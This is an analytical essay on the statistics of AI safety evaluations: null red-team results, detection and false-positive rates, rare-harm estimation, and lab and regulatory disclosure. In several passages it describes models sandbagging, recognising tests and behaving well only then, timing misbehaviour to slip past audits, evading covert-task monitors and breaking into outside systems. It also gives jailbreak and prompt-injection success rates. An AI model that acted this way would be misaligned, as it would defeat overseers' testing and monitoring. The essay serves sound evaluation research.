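| Ferrara's models, yes-or-no answers | 0.5007 | Less than 0.0015 from 0.5 | Not shown | Yes |

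The human auditors and the lie detector had the same AUROC, but only the lie detector's result can be distinguished from chance. That result came from 223 rewritten stories, each by a different person.

A result can also differ from chance and still be close to it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models' safety scores depend on how a program organises their work. The researchers chose a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference they thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. One way of organising the work had a statistically significant effect that was smaller than this margin. Similarly, in a large enough study of auditors, an accuracy of 51% could be significantly different from chance but too close to it to be useful.

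### Fixing the stopping point in advance

The calculations above assume that organisers fix the number of judgements before collecting any. If they instead test the results after each batch and stop as soon as they reach significance, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, evaluators who are only guessing will appear to differ from chance about 14% of the time. With ten tests, the figure is about 19%.

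Organisers can still stop early if they plan for it. One standard rule for five looks at the data allows stopping at any look only if the p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This makes the maximum sample about 23% larger. A study that needed 194 judgements would plan for up to 239, though it would often finish sooner if the evaluators were 60% accurate. For an equivalence test, the organisers also need to fix the margin in advance, or they could choose one just wide enough to fit the result.

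A preregistered analysis can still be corrected. Pfründer and colleagues preregistered a test of whether their detector's performance fell to chance, then realised that the test treated bootstrap resamples as independent observations. A computer can produce any number of resamples, so the test could have made almost any difference look significant. They replaced it and reported the change.

The plan should also specify which cases count, so that organisers can't choose them after seeing the results. In the research sabotage game, the human auditors would look either slightly skilled or no better than chance, depending on whether the first four projects were included.

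## What finding nothing shows about a rare behaviour

Many evaluations find no misbehaviour. For example, a red team might send a model 520 harmful requests and get no harmful reply, or work for a month without finding a jailbreak. This puts an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves under the test conditions, but the bound is often higher than people might expect.

### The rule of three

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it misbehaves in none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one bad output more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

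| Trials, none with a bad output | 95% upper bound on the rate | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1 in 11 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero. But even the bound in the last row leaves room for a lot of harm, since a model that misbehaved on one request in 701 would do so about 1,400 times in a million such requests. The figure of 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed.

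The trials also have to be independent. Lamerton and Roger detected no secret loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name. They collected 30 answers from each model with each technique, sampling ten prompts three times each. If the three answers to a prompt always agreed, there were only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 26%. Benchmark prompts are often not independent either, because writers produce many of them from one template. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, which puts the bound near 2%.

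The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

Even small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful paraphrase raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

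### From trials to hours

The rule of three also applies to time. If a team finds flaws at a constant rate of λ per hour, it will find nothing in *T* hours with probability e^(−λ*T*), so the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/*T*. If a team finds nothing in 160 hours, the blue team's budget for the first phase of the sandbagging game, the bound is 3/160, or about 0.019 findings per hour, which is one every 53 hours on average.

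At that rate, another 160 hours of the same work would succeed 95% of the time. That is the extreme case, but lower rates are not very reassuring either. At a rate of 0.0043 per hour, any 160 hours of work has a 50% chance of success, even if the previous 160 hours found nothing. If every rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of success in the second 160 hours would also be 50%.

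This calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive and that an unsuccessful hour has no effect on the next. Learning violates both assumptions. Suppose a team's hourly rate of success grows in proportion to the time it has already spent, and that it had a 50% chance of success in its first 160 hours. If it finds nothing, its chance in the next 160 hours is 87.5%, because its average rate is three times as high as in the first 160. A team can also run out of ideas, in which case its next 160 hours will add little and a fresh team would probably do better. Readers can't tell from the total number of hours whether either has happened.

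According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5 and its sister model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If "thousands" meant 3,000 comparable hours, the upper bound on the rate of finding one would be 0.001 per hour. Even a rate that low could matter, because a thousand people trying for three hours each would put in as much time in an afternoon, though most would be less skilled.

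Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of the model's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. The testers had reported finding no universal jailbreaks, and the Amazon method was much narrower, so it did not contradict their result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, although Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

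Evaluators can also express a null result in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that FAR.AI's attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. A cost is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a number of hours, but this figure covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried.

### How far a null result should change a verdict

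An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how likely it is that a model is unsafe. Kaur approaches that question by comparing two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable:

1. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the evaluation procedure finds harm if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds harm if the model is acceptable.
2. A null result then has probability 1 − *q*₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − *q*₀ if it is acceptable.
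3. The likelihood ratio of the null result is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). For *n* independent runs that all find nothing, raise this to the power *n*.
4. Multiply the odds that the model is unsafe, as they stood before the test, by the likelihood ratio.

A ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The next table applies these steps to two invented procedures that both find harm in 90% of unsafe models. In each case, the developer initially estimates a 50% probability that the model is unsafe.

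| | *q*₁ = 0.9, *q*₀ = 0.1 | *q*₁ = 0.9, *q*₀ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one null result | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 |
| Probability of "unsafe" after one null result | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of "unsafe" after five null results | 0.002% | 12% |
| Probability of "unsafe" after one finding of harm | 90% | 51% |

Five null results from the second procedure provide slightly less evidence than one from the first. If *q*₀ were also 0.9, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, and neither a success nor a failure would be evidence about whether the model is unsafe. An attack success rate gives readers only the probability of success against unsafe models, not *q*₀, so a procedure with a 90% success rate could be excellent or worthless.

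The conclusion also depends on how likely the behaviour seemed before testing. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, so it would be reasonable to start out 95% sure that a new model has one. A null result with a likelihood ratio of 0.11 would lower that only to 68%.

### A hundred probes in one campaign

An evaluator who uses the formula for repeated runs has to know what counts as a run. In a fixed benchmark, each prompt is a run. When an expert adapts each probe to the last reply, the whole campaign is one run, even if it contains a hundred probes.

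Counting probes instead of campaigns can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Counting a hundred clean probes as separate trials would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. One clean campaign puts the upper bound on the campaign success rate at 95%, which is almost no information. Ten independent clean campaigns lower that bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%. Few developers could pay for 59 expert campaigns, so a null result from experts has to rest mainly on evidence that each campaign was likely to succeed against an unsafe model.

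Published figures can leave the unit unclear even for fixed prompts. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. If each case was a prompt with one to five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card does not give this rate, which matters more to users than the rate per prompt because they receive individual responses.

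### When the target hides better than the control

Evaluators usually estimate *q*₁ by running the procedure on a positive control. Without one, they can't tell whether a null result came from a sound model or a weak procedure. The estimate needs a fair number of runs. If the procedure finds the flaw in nine of ten runs on the control, the 95% Wilson interval for *q*₁ is 60% to 98%. With *q*₀ at 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a single null result could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.02.

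A larger problem is that the real target may be harder to catch than the control. Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 for the control but only 0.3 for a flawed target whose behaviour is better hidden. A null result should then lower a 50% probability of "unsafe" to 44%, but a developer who used the control's *q*₁ would lower it to 10%. Gaps this large are plausible. In AuditBench, investigators succeeded less than half as often on one group of models as on another that had the same behaviours but different training.

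A target that recognises the test causes a similar error. Suppose a flawed model recognised the test in 41% of campaigns and behaved perfectly in those campaigns. GPT-6 Astra voiced such awareness about as often in Apollo Research's tests. The procedure's true *q*₁ would fall from 0.9 to 0.53, and a null result would lower the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 34%, rather than to 10%. Running more campaigns might not help much, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will tend to pass all of them.

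Where nobody can measure *q*₀, Kaur's advice is to use the highest plausible value, which makes the null result count for less.

### How many prompts a rare harm needs

For a fixed benchmark, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the rates of harmful output per prompt. Kaur's sample sizes assume that an acceptable model misbehaves half as often as an unsafe one. The columns give the unsafe model's rate, and every prompt has to get a clean result.

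| What the clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

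The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, the developer needs the hundredfold cut. That takes 915 prompts for a harm at 1 in 100, which is easy to run, and over 92,000 for a harm at 1 in 10,000. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. The prompt counts would be about half as large if "acceptable" meant that the model never misbehaves, so part of the difficulty comes from Kaur's choice of hypotheses.

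For common harms, a clean benchmark run is better evidence than critics sometimes admit. If an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about 14-fold. Kaur correctly describes this as stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but this is easy to misread because a single failure also favours the acceptable hypothesis, by a factor of about seven, since an unsafe model would have produced about five harmful replies. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run still favours the acceptable hypothesis, but a single failure favours the unsafe one and is the stronger evidence.

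Comparing two models takes many more prompts than testing one. To detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for a one-sided test at the 5% level, or about 4,700 for a two-sided test. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is only 23%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but very little evidence that it is safer than the old model.

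### Getting more from each sample

Kaur's limits assume that each trial yields only a pass or a fail. Kaur concedes that the limits would change if adaptive methods could find rare harms without needing proportionally more trials as the harms become rarer. Recent work shows that this is possible, at least when evaluators have the model's weights and know which behaviour they are looking for.

The simplest improvement is to repeat each request many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% had got at least one. The judge's errors accumulate over so many samples and could account for some of this increase.

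Repeated sampling still needs thousands of samples to see a rare reply even once. Importance sampling needs fewer. Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration:

estimate = average of *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge labels reply *x* harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's replies are harmful, compared with 1 in 10 of the altered model's, and the alteration makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful. Each has a weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original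 model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

In practice, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also retrained the altered model to favour the rare event. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. But they tested for particular tokens in the output, which are much easier to check for than misconduct, and their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters.

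Importance sampling can also fail without any obvious sign. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful reply that the original does give, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting the budget towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. This still requires some way to recognise such replies early.

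Another approach is to extrapolate from many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each query in a test set elicits a given behaviour, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set. The method relies on a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts under fairly general conditions. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻³ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives a highest probability of about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000.

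Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these tests the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability directly even if the model never produced it. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of harmful replies in general, and still predicted the worst cases among unseen paraphrases well.

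Forecasting extracts more information from a null result because it distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of eliciting harm from one with a 1-in-a-billion chance, even if both produced a harmless reply. But Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, and they assumed that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapt to the model. The method also underestimated the worst query's probability of eliciting harm in about a third of forecasts, which could give a developer false confidence.

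An adaptive attacker can find a failure that random prompts would miss, but finding it does not show how often it happens. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search may find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one by searching the wrong kind of input. A red team's null result therefore can't be converted into a rate of harm in ordinary use, however hard the team searched.

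None of these methods would have exposed the secret loyalty to an auditor who did not know what to look for, because the auditor must define a behaviour before estimating how often it occurs. The methods also measure the model only where evaluators sample it, so if a model behaves better during tests, the estimate will be too low for real use even if it is accurate for the tests. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts on real traffic after release, which would reduce that problem, though some users may already have encountered the behaviour by then.

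## What laboratories disclose and what rules ask for

To weigh a null result, a reader needs to know how much effort the evaluators put in, how often their procedure catches a known flaw, and how often it flags a sound model. Developers usually publish some information about the effort behind their automated tests but much less about human effort, and they publish detection and false-positive rates even more rarely. European rules call for some of the missing information, but mainly in a report to the regulator.

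### One system card in detail

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 devotes nearly 50 pages to alignment. Conditions vary by evaluation, so the table lists four evaluations separately, with the card's section numbers. "Not given" means that the section on that evaluation omits the information.

| | Automated audit (6.4) | White-box review (6.6.1) | Sandbagging check (6.6.2) | Covert-task tests (6.7.1, 6.7.2) |
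|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Claude Mythos 5, with and without safety training; Mythos 5 as judge | A Claude-based investigator, then people | An unnamed grader model | Claude Opus 4.8 as monitor |
| Effort | About 4,100 investigations; no turn or token limit given | Not given | 800 transcripts | 24 tasks in the first test; number of attempts not given |
| Tools and access | Can rewind conversations, write the target's replies and give it real computers to use | Natural language autoencoder | Transcripts only | Full transcript, in one condition without the reasoning |
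| Prior knowledge | About 2,100 scenarios and a reference library | Transcripts already flagged as concerning | Random samples | The prompt Anthropic uses for internal monitoring |
| False-positive rate | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Positive control | Not given | Not given | Not given | Every run, because the model has orders to misbehave |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals | Not given | Not given | 95% intervals |

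The card describes human work only in total. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and the whole assessment took "many person-days of expert time". That phrase could mean ten days or two hundred, and it doesn't specify the number of experts or their fields.

The automated audit is much better documented. For example, readers can see that Mythos 5 judged every transcript, including those in which it was the target, and can check for favouritism. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports testing whether its models grade a transcript more kindly when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of about 0.1 points out of 10, so Mythos 5 was probably not biased in this way.

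The sandbagging check is harder to weigh because no detection rate is given. A grader model read 500 transcripts from a version of the model without safety training and 300 from Mythos 5.1, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, the upper bounds on the rate of sandbagging are 0.6% and 1%, but only if the grader recognises sandbagging whenever it occurs. The blue team in the sandbagging game also read transcripts, and it still recommended deploying Cedar. Anthropic fairly calls the check "lightweight", and it adds little to the case that the model is not sandbagging.

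The white-box review used only activations from an early snapshot of the model and transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. The review can therefore show what sort of hidden reasoning occurs, but not how often it occurs in the released model.

Only the covert-task tests include a positive control. The model is told to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without making a monitor suspicious. In LinuxArena, where the tasks involve administering real computers, Mythos 5.1 with extended thinking off finished the harmful task in about half of its attempts. It did so undetected in about 22% of attempts, so the monitor missed roughly four in ten of the completed attacks. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags honest work at the same threshold, so readers can't tell whether a stricter threshold would flag too much of it. The intervals also come from resampling attempts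 and not tasks, so they apply to these particular tasks and would probably be wider for harmful tasks in general.

### Failures that developers report themselves

Developers sometimes learn their detection rate by accident, when a model that passed an audit later misbehaves. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Outside evaluators had caught the recent cases, which the company's internal evaluations had missed.

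The Mythos 5.1 card also lists seven possible blind spots in the automated audit, including very long tasks, groups of AI agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in). Even without numbers, readers can use a list like this to tell which null results to discount.

Anthropic has since added tests for some of the gaps. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the audit now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and that Opus 5.5 has the best scores of any model so far. Because the audit has changed, the comparison is sound only if Anthropic also ran the new version on the older models.

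The most informative passage in the Mythos 5.1 card is about training rather than testing. Anthropic found that about half of the environments it used to teach the model to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Staff had tested new environments for such weaknesses before using them. Anthropic says they missed these because the older models they tested with weren't capable enough to find them, and because they hadn't rechecked older environments after improving their checks. The company later found that weaker models could find more of the weaknesses when given much more computing time and better instructions. The passage shows clearly how a verdict of "no problem found" depended on the evaluator's skill and budget, without revealing how to attack the released model.

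System cards feed into broader risk reports, which combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, the training process itself, and the alignment assessment. The alignment assessment supports only "unlikely". Doubts about how reliably the assessment detects misalignment therefore weaken the overall conclusion but don't necessarily overturn it.

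### Other developers and outside evaluators

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra omits the private testers' hours, but a September 9 revision clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. If a test existed during training, the developer may have trained the model on similar situations, so passing the test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in new ones.

Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro treated misalignment mostly as a question of capability. The tests measured whether the model was good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation to get around human oversight. The results therefore can't go in the same columns as those of an alignment audit.

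Outside evaluators can be more precise about the conditions they worked under. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. However, METR was assessing whether the model would speed up AI research and states that it did not assess alignment. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November card for Mythos 5.2 also includes a METR report on capabilities.

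Access can also narrow as models improve. Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, which stop a dangerous exchange or pass it to an older model. The requirement came up in a prompt injection test, where the older Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. A report on such a test needs to name every model that answered. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training, so some deeper testing is still possible.

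### What the European code asks for

The most detailed official requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so.

The chapter applies to alignment evaluations as well as tests of dangerous capabilities. Signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the chapter lists a model's propensities, including misalignment with human intent, as possible sources of risk.

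Its third appendix covers several of the evaluation conditions:

- **Expertise.** Evaluation teams should combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk. A relevant doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years of applied experience would indicate this.
- **Time.** Teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an indication for most risks and methods.
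- **Resources.** Teams need enough staff, engineering support and computing for long runs and repeats.
- **Elicitation.** Teams should use methods that reduce the chance of underestimating the model or of being deceived by it, for example through sandbagging.
- **Independence.** Outside evaluators should test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

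METR had ten days with GPT-6 Astra and Apollo Research had three, both less than the 20-day figure. These shorter periods are not necessarily breaches, because the figure is an example rather than a minimum, and it includes preparation and analysis, which outside evaluators can partly do without access to the model.

The chapter's indications of expertise are credentials, but neither the lie-detection studies nor the research sabotage game showed that credentials predict detection. A doctorate may still matter for designing a good test. But the chapter doesn't explicitly require detection or false-positive rates, so a developer could satisfy this part of the code with a highly qualified team whose detection rate nobody has measured.

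The code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains how evaluators tested it, how they elicited its behaviour, and what access and resources the internal and external teams had. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the public, signatories need only publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore hold some of the facts that are missing from the public cards.

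### American laws and voluntary standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and thereby causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The law can therefore cover alignment evaluations, but it doesn't require developers to report hours, tools or error rates.

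SB 53 also requires developers to report some deception to the state as an incident. The rule applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except during evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. The exception makes sense, since developers might otherwise avoid testing for deception, but it means that incident reports won't include the findings of alignment evaluations.

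New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. Those records would have covered most of the evaluation conditions, but the requirement would not have made any of them public. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced much of the text with wording close to California's.

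Voluntary standards are more specific, but most of them were not written with alignment in mind.

| Rule or standard | Does it cover alignment evaluations? | What it asks for about the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes | Expertise, time, access and resources, mostly reported to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Where they bear on catastrophic risk | Summaries of results and the extent of outside involvement |
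| New York's RAISE Act | Where they bear on catastrophic risk | Similar to California |
| STREAM | No, only chemical and biological benchmarks | Scoring, elicitation, uncertainty and the conditions for human comparison groups |
| AEF-1 | Yes, if a third party does the evaluation | Independence, access and transparency |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Only if they are automated benchmarks | Test settings, analysis and reporting |
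| *Best Practice*, from the international network | No | Power analysis, among other practices |

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to a full reporting template. Its criteria for comparing a model with people include reporting who the people were and what time, resources and incentives they had. Readers need nearly the same information about auditors. However, people in a comparison group take the same test as the model, while an auditor investigates the model and can reach the wrong conclusion about it. An alignment version could therefore keep these fields but would have to add auditors' error rates.

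AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It would help readers tell whether an evaluator was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but it is less useful for judging whether the evaluator was able to reach the correct one.

Governments are still developing guidance. AISI reported in July 2026 that the international network of AI institutes had met in Seoul to continue its work on best practice. Automated benchmarks are a sensible place for NIST and the network to start, because anyone can rerun the same test with the same settings. Alignment audits with adaptive questioning have no such fixed procedure, so interpreting their results depends more on a description of the auditor.

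### Points for the attacker

Computer security has long had a way to state results relative to an attacker. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, evaluators look for attacks on a product and score how demanding each one is by adding up points for five factors. The table gives some of the values from the scheme's evaluation manual.

| Factor | Lowest | Intermediate example | Highest |
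|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). Suppose the easiest attack on a product takes a month of an expert's time, with public information, moderate opportunity and standard equipment. The attack scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14, so it requires moderate potential, and the product is rated as resistant only to attackers below that level.

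The scale would need finer steps for AI models. The jailbreak that took UK AISI's expert seven hours would score about 6, all for expertise, because an attack that takes up to a day adds no points for time. The ten-minute jailbreak would score no higher, so both models would fall into the lowest band, although one was far harder to break than the other.

Reporting results for attackers of different strength can still be very informative. Anthropic published results from two versions of an automated attacker that Gray Swan built to test coding models against prompt injection. The second version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and both had practised on the same scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking but lacked special defences against such attacks:

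| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust model in the first column and the least robust in the second. Someone who saw only the first column would have preferred it to Fable 5.1, which was more robust in the second. However, the stronger attacker's successes in the Fable 5.1 figures were all against Opus 4.8, which had taken over after a classifier intervened. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

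### Minutes for the safe

Under a standard from the American testing company UL, a safe rated TL-30 has a door that withstood 30 minutes of attack with a specified set of tools, including drills, saws and grinding wheels. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a certain size through it. A TRTL-30 safe also withstood cutting torches, and "x6" at the end of a rating means it applies to all six sides.

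The 30 minutes are net working time, so the clock stops when the testers put down their tools to rest or think. The whole attempt can take much longer. The research sabotage game measured its 90 minutes in a similar way.

A safe's burglary rating specifies the tools used in testing and what counts as success, so a buyer can judge whether local burglars are likely to have a torch. The rating doesn't cover tools that the testers didn't use. Reporting that a model withstood a certain number of expert hours with specified access would be useful in the same way, at least for jailbreaks, where the tester stands in for an outside attacker and a longer time to the first success means a safer product.

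Testing time means something different for hidden misalignment, because the tester is looking for a flaw already in the model rather than trying to break in. If an auditor takes 200 hours to discover that a model sabotages research, the flaw was well hidden and a shorter audit would have missed it, so the 200 hours shouldn't count in the model's favor. If the auditor finds nothing in 200 hours, the model may be sound or may hide its flaw even better. A "200-hour rating" would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

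A safe also behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, while a model might not. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent, because their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A longer official test would not have exposed this. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which corresponds to monitoring a model in real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

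Safe ratings and the Common Criteria also have no false-positive rate, because a successful attack proves that the product can be broken. An auditor who announces that a model is deceptive may be mistaken, as the blue team was about Baobab and Yew. An alignment verdict therefore needs a false-positive rate and a positive control, meaning a model with a known flaw that is hidden about as well as the developer fears a real model might hide one.

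### Would fuller disclosure do harm?

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that details of an evaluation could help attackers. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Mythos 5.1 alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and its instructions list what it prefers not to publish: competitively sensitive information, material that draws attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it can't yet support. These concerns are reasonable, but few apply to evaluation conditions. OpenAI published the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 without explaining how the jailbreak worked. Attackers could still learn from a very short time which model to try first, so there is a case for delaying such a figure until the developer has fixed the weakness.

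SB 53 offers a workable compromise on secrecy. Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to keep the full version for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. That description lets readers distinguish a false-positive rate that the developer withheld from one that nobody measured.

Test descriptions that developers publish might also end up in training data and help later models recognise the tests. Models are already good at working out where they are. When AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox with countermeasures, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This is a strong reason to keep the scenarios themselves private.

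Even the number of tests could be useful to a deceptive model. Anthropic examines whether its models can take an action so rarely that it would probably occur only after release. A model that knew an audit had about 4,100 investigations could misbehave in one of every 100,000 conversations. If each investigation were a single conversation, the model would have a 96% chance of never misbehaving during the audit. But it wouldn't need the exact figure, because it could safely assume that a company runs fewer tests than it has customers. Withholding the number would therefore hinder readers more than the model.

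Cost is a more serious objection to reporting some kinds of information than others. A developer already has logs of turns, tokens and tools, and can easily count them. Measuring detection rates requires model organisms and repeated audits, and a small outside team with ten days of access can't be expected to build its own model organisms. The developer could supply them, though, and Kaur's calculations suggest that the money would be well spent. If an unsafe model fails on one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a null result from one campaign that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. Nobody can know that a campaign is that good without measuring its detection rates. Evaluators can also save on repeats with AISI's optstop tool, which keeps running tests where the results are uncertain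 and stops where they are precise enough.

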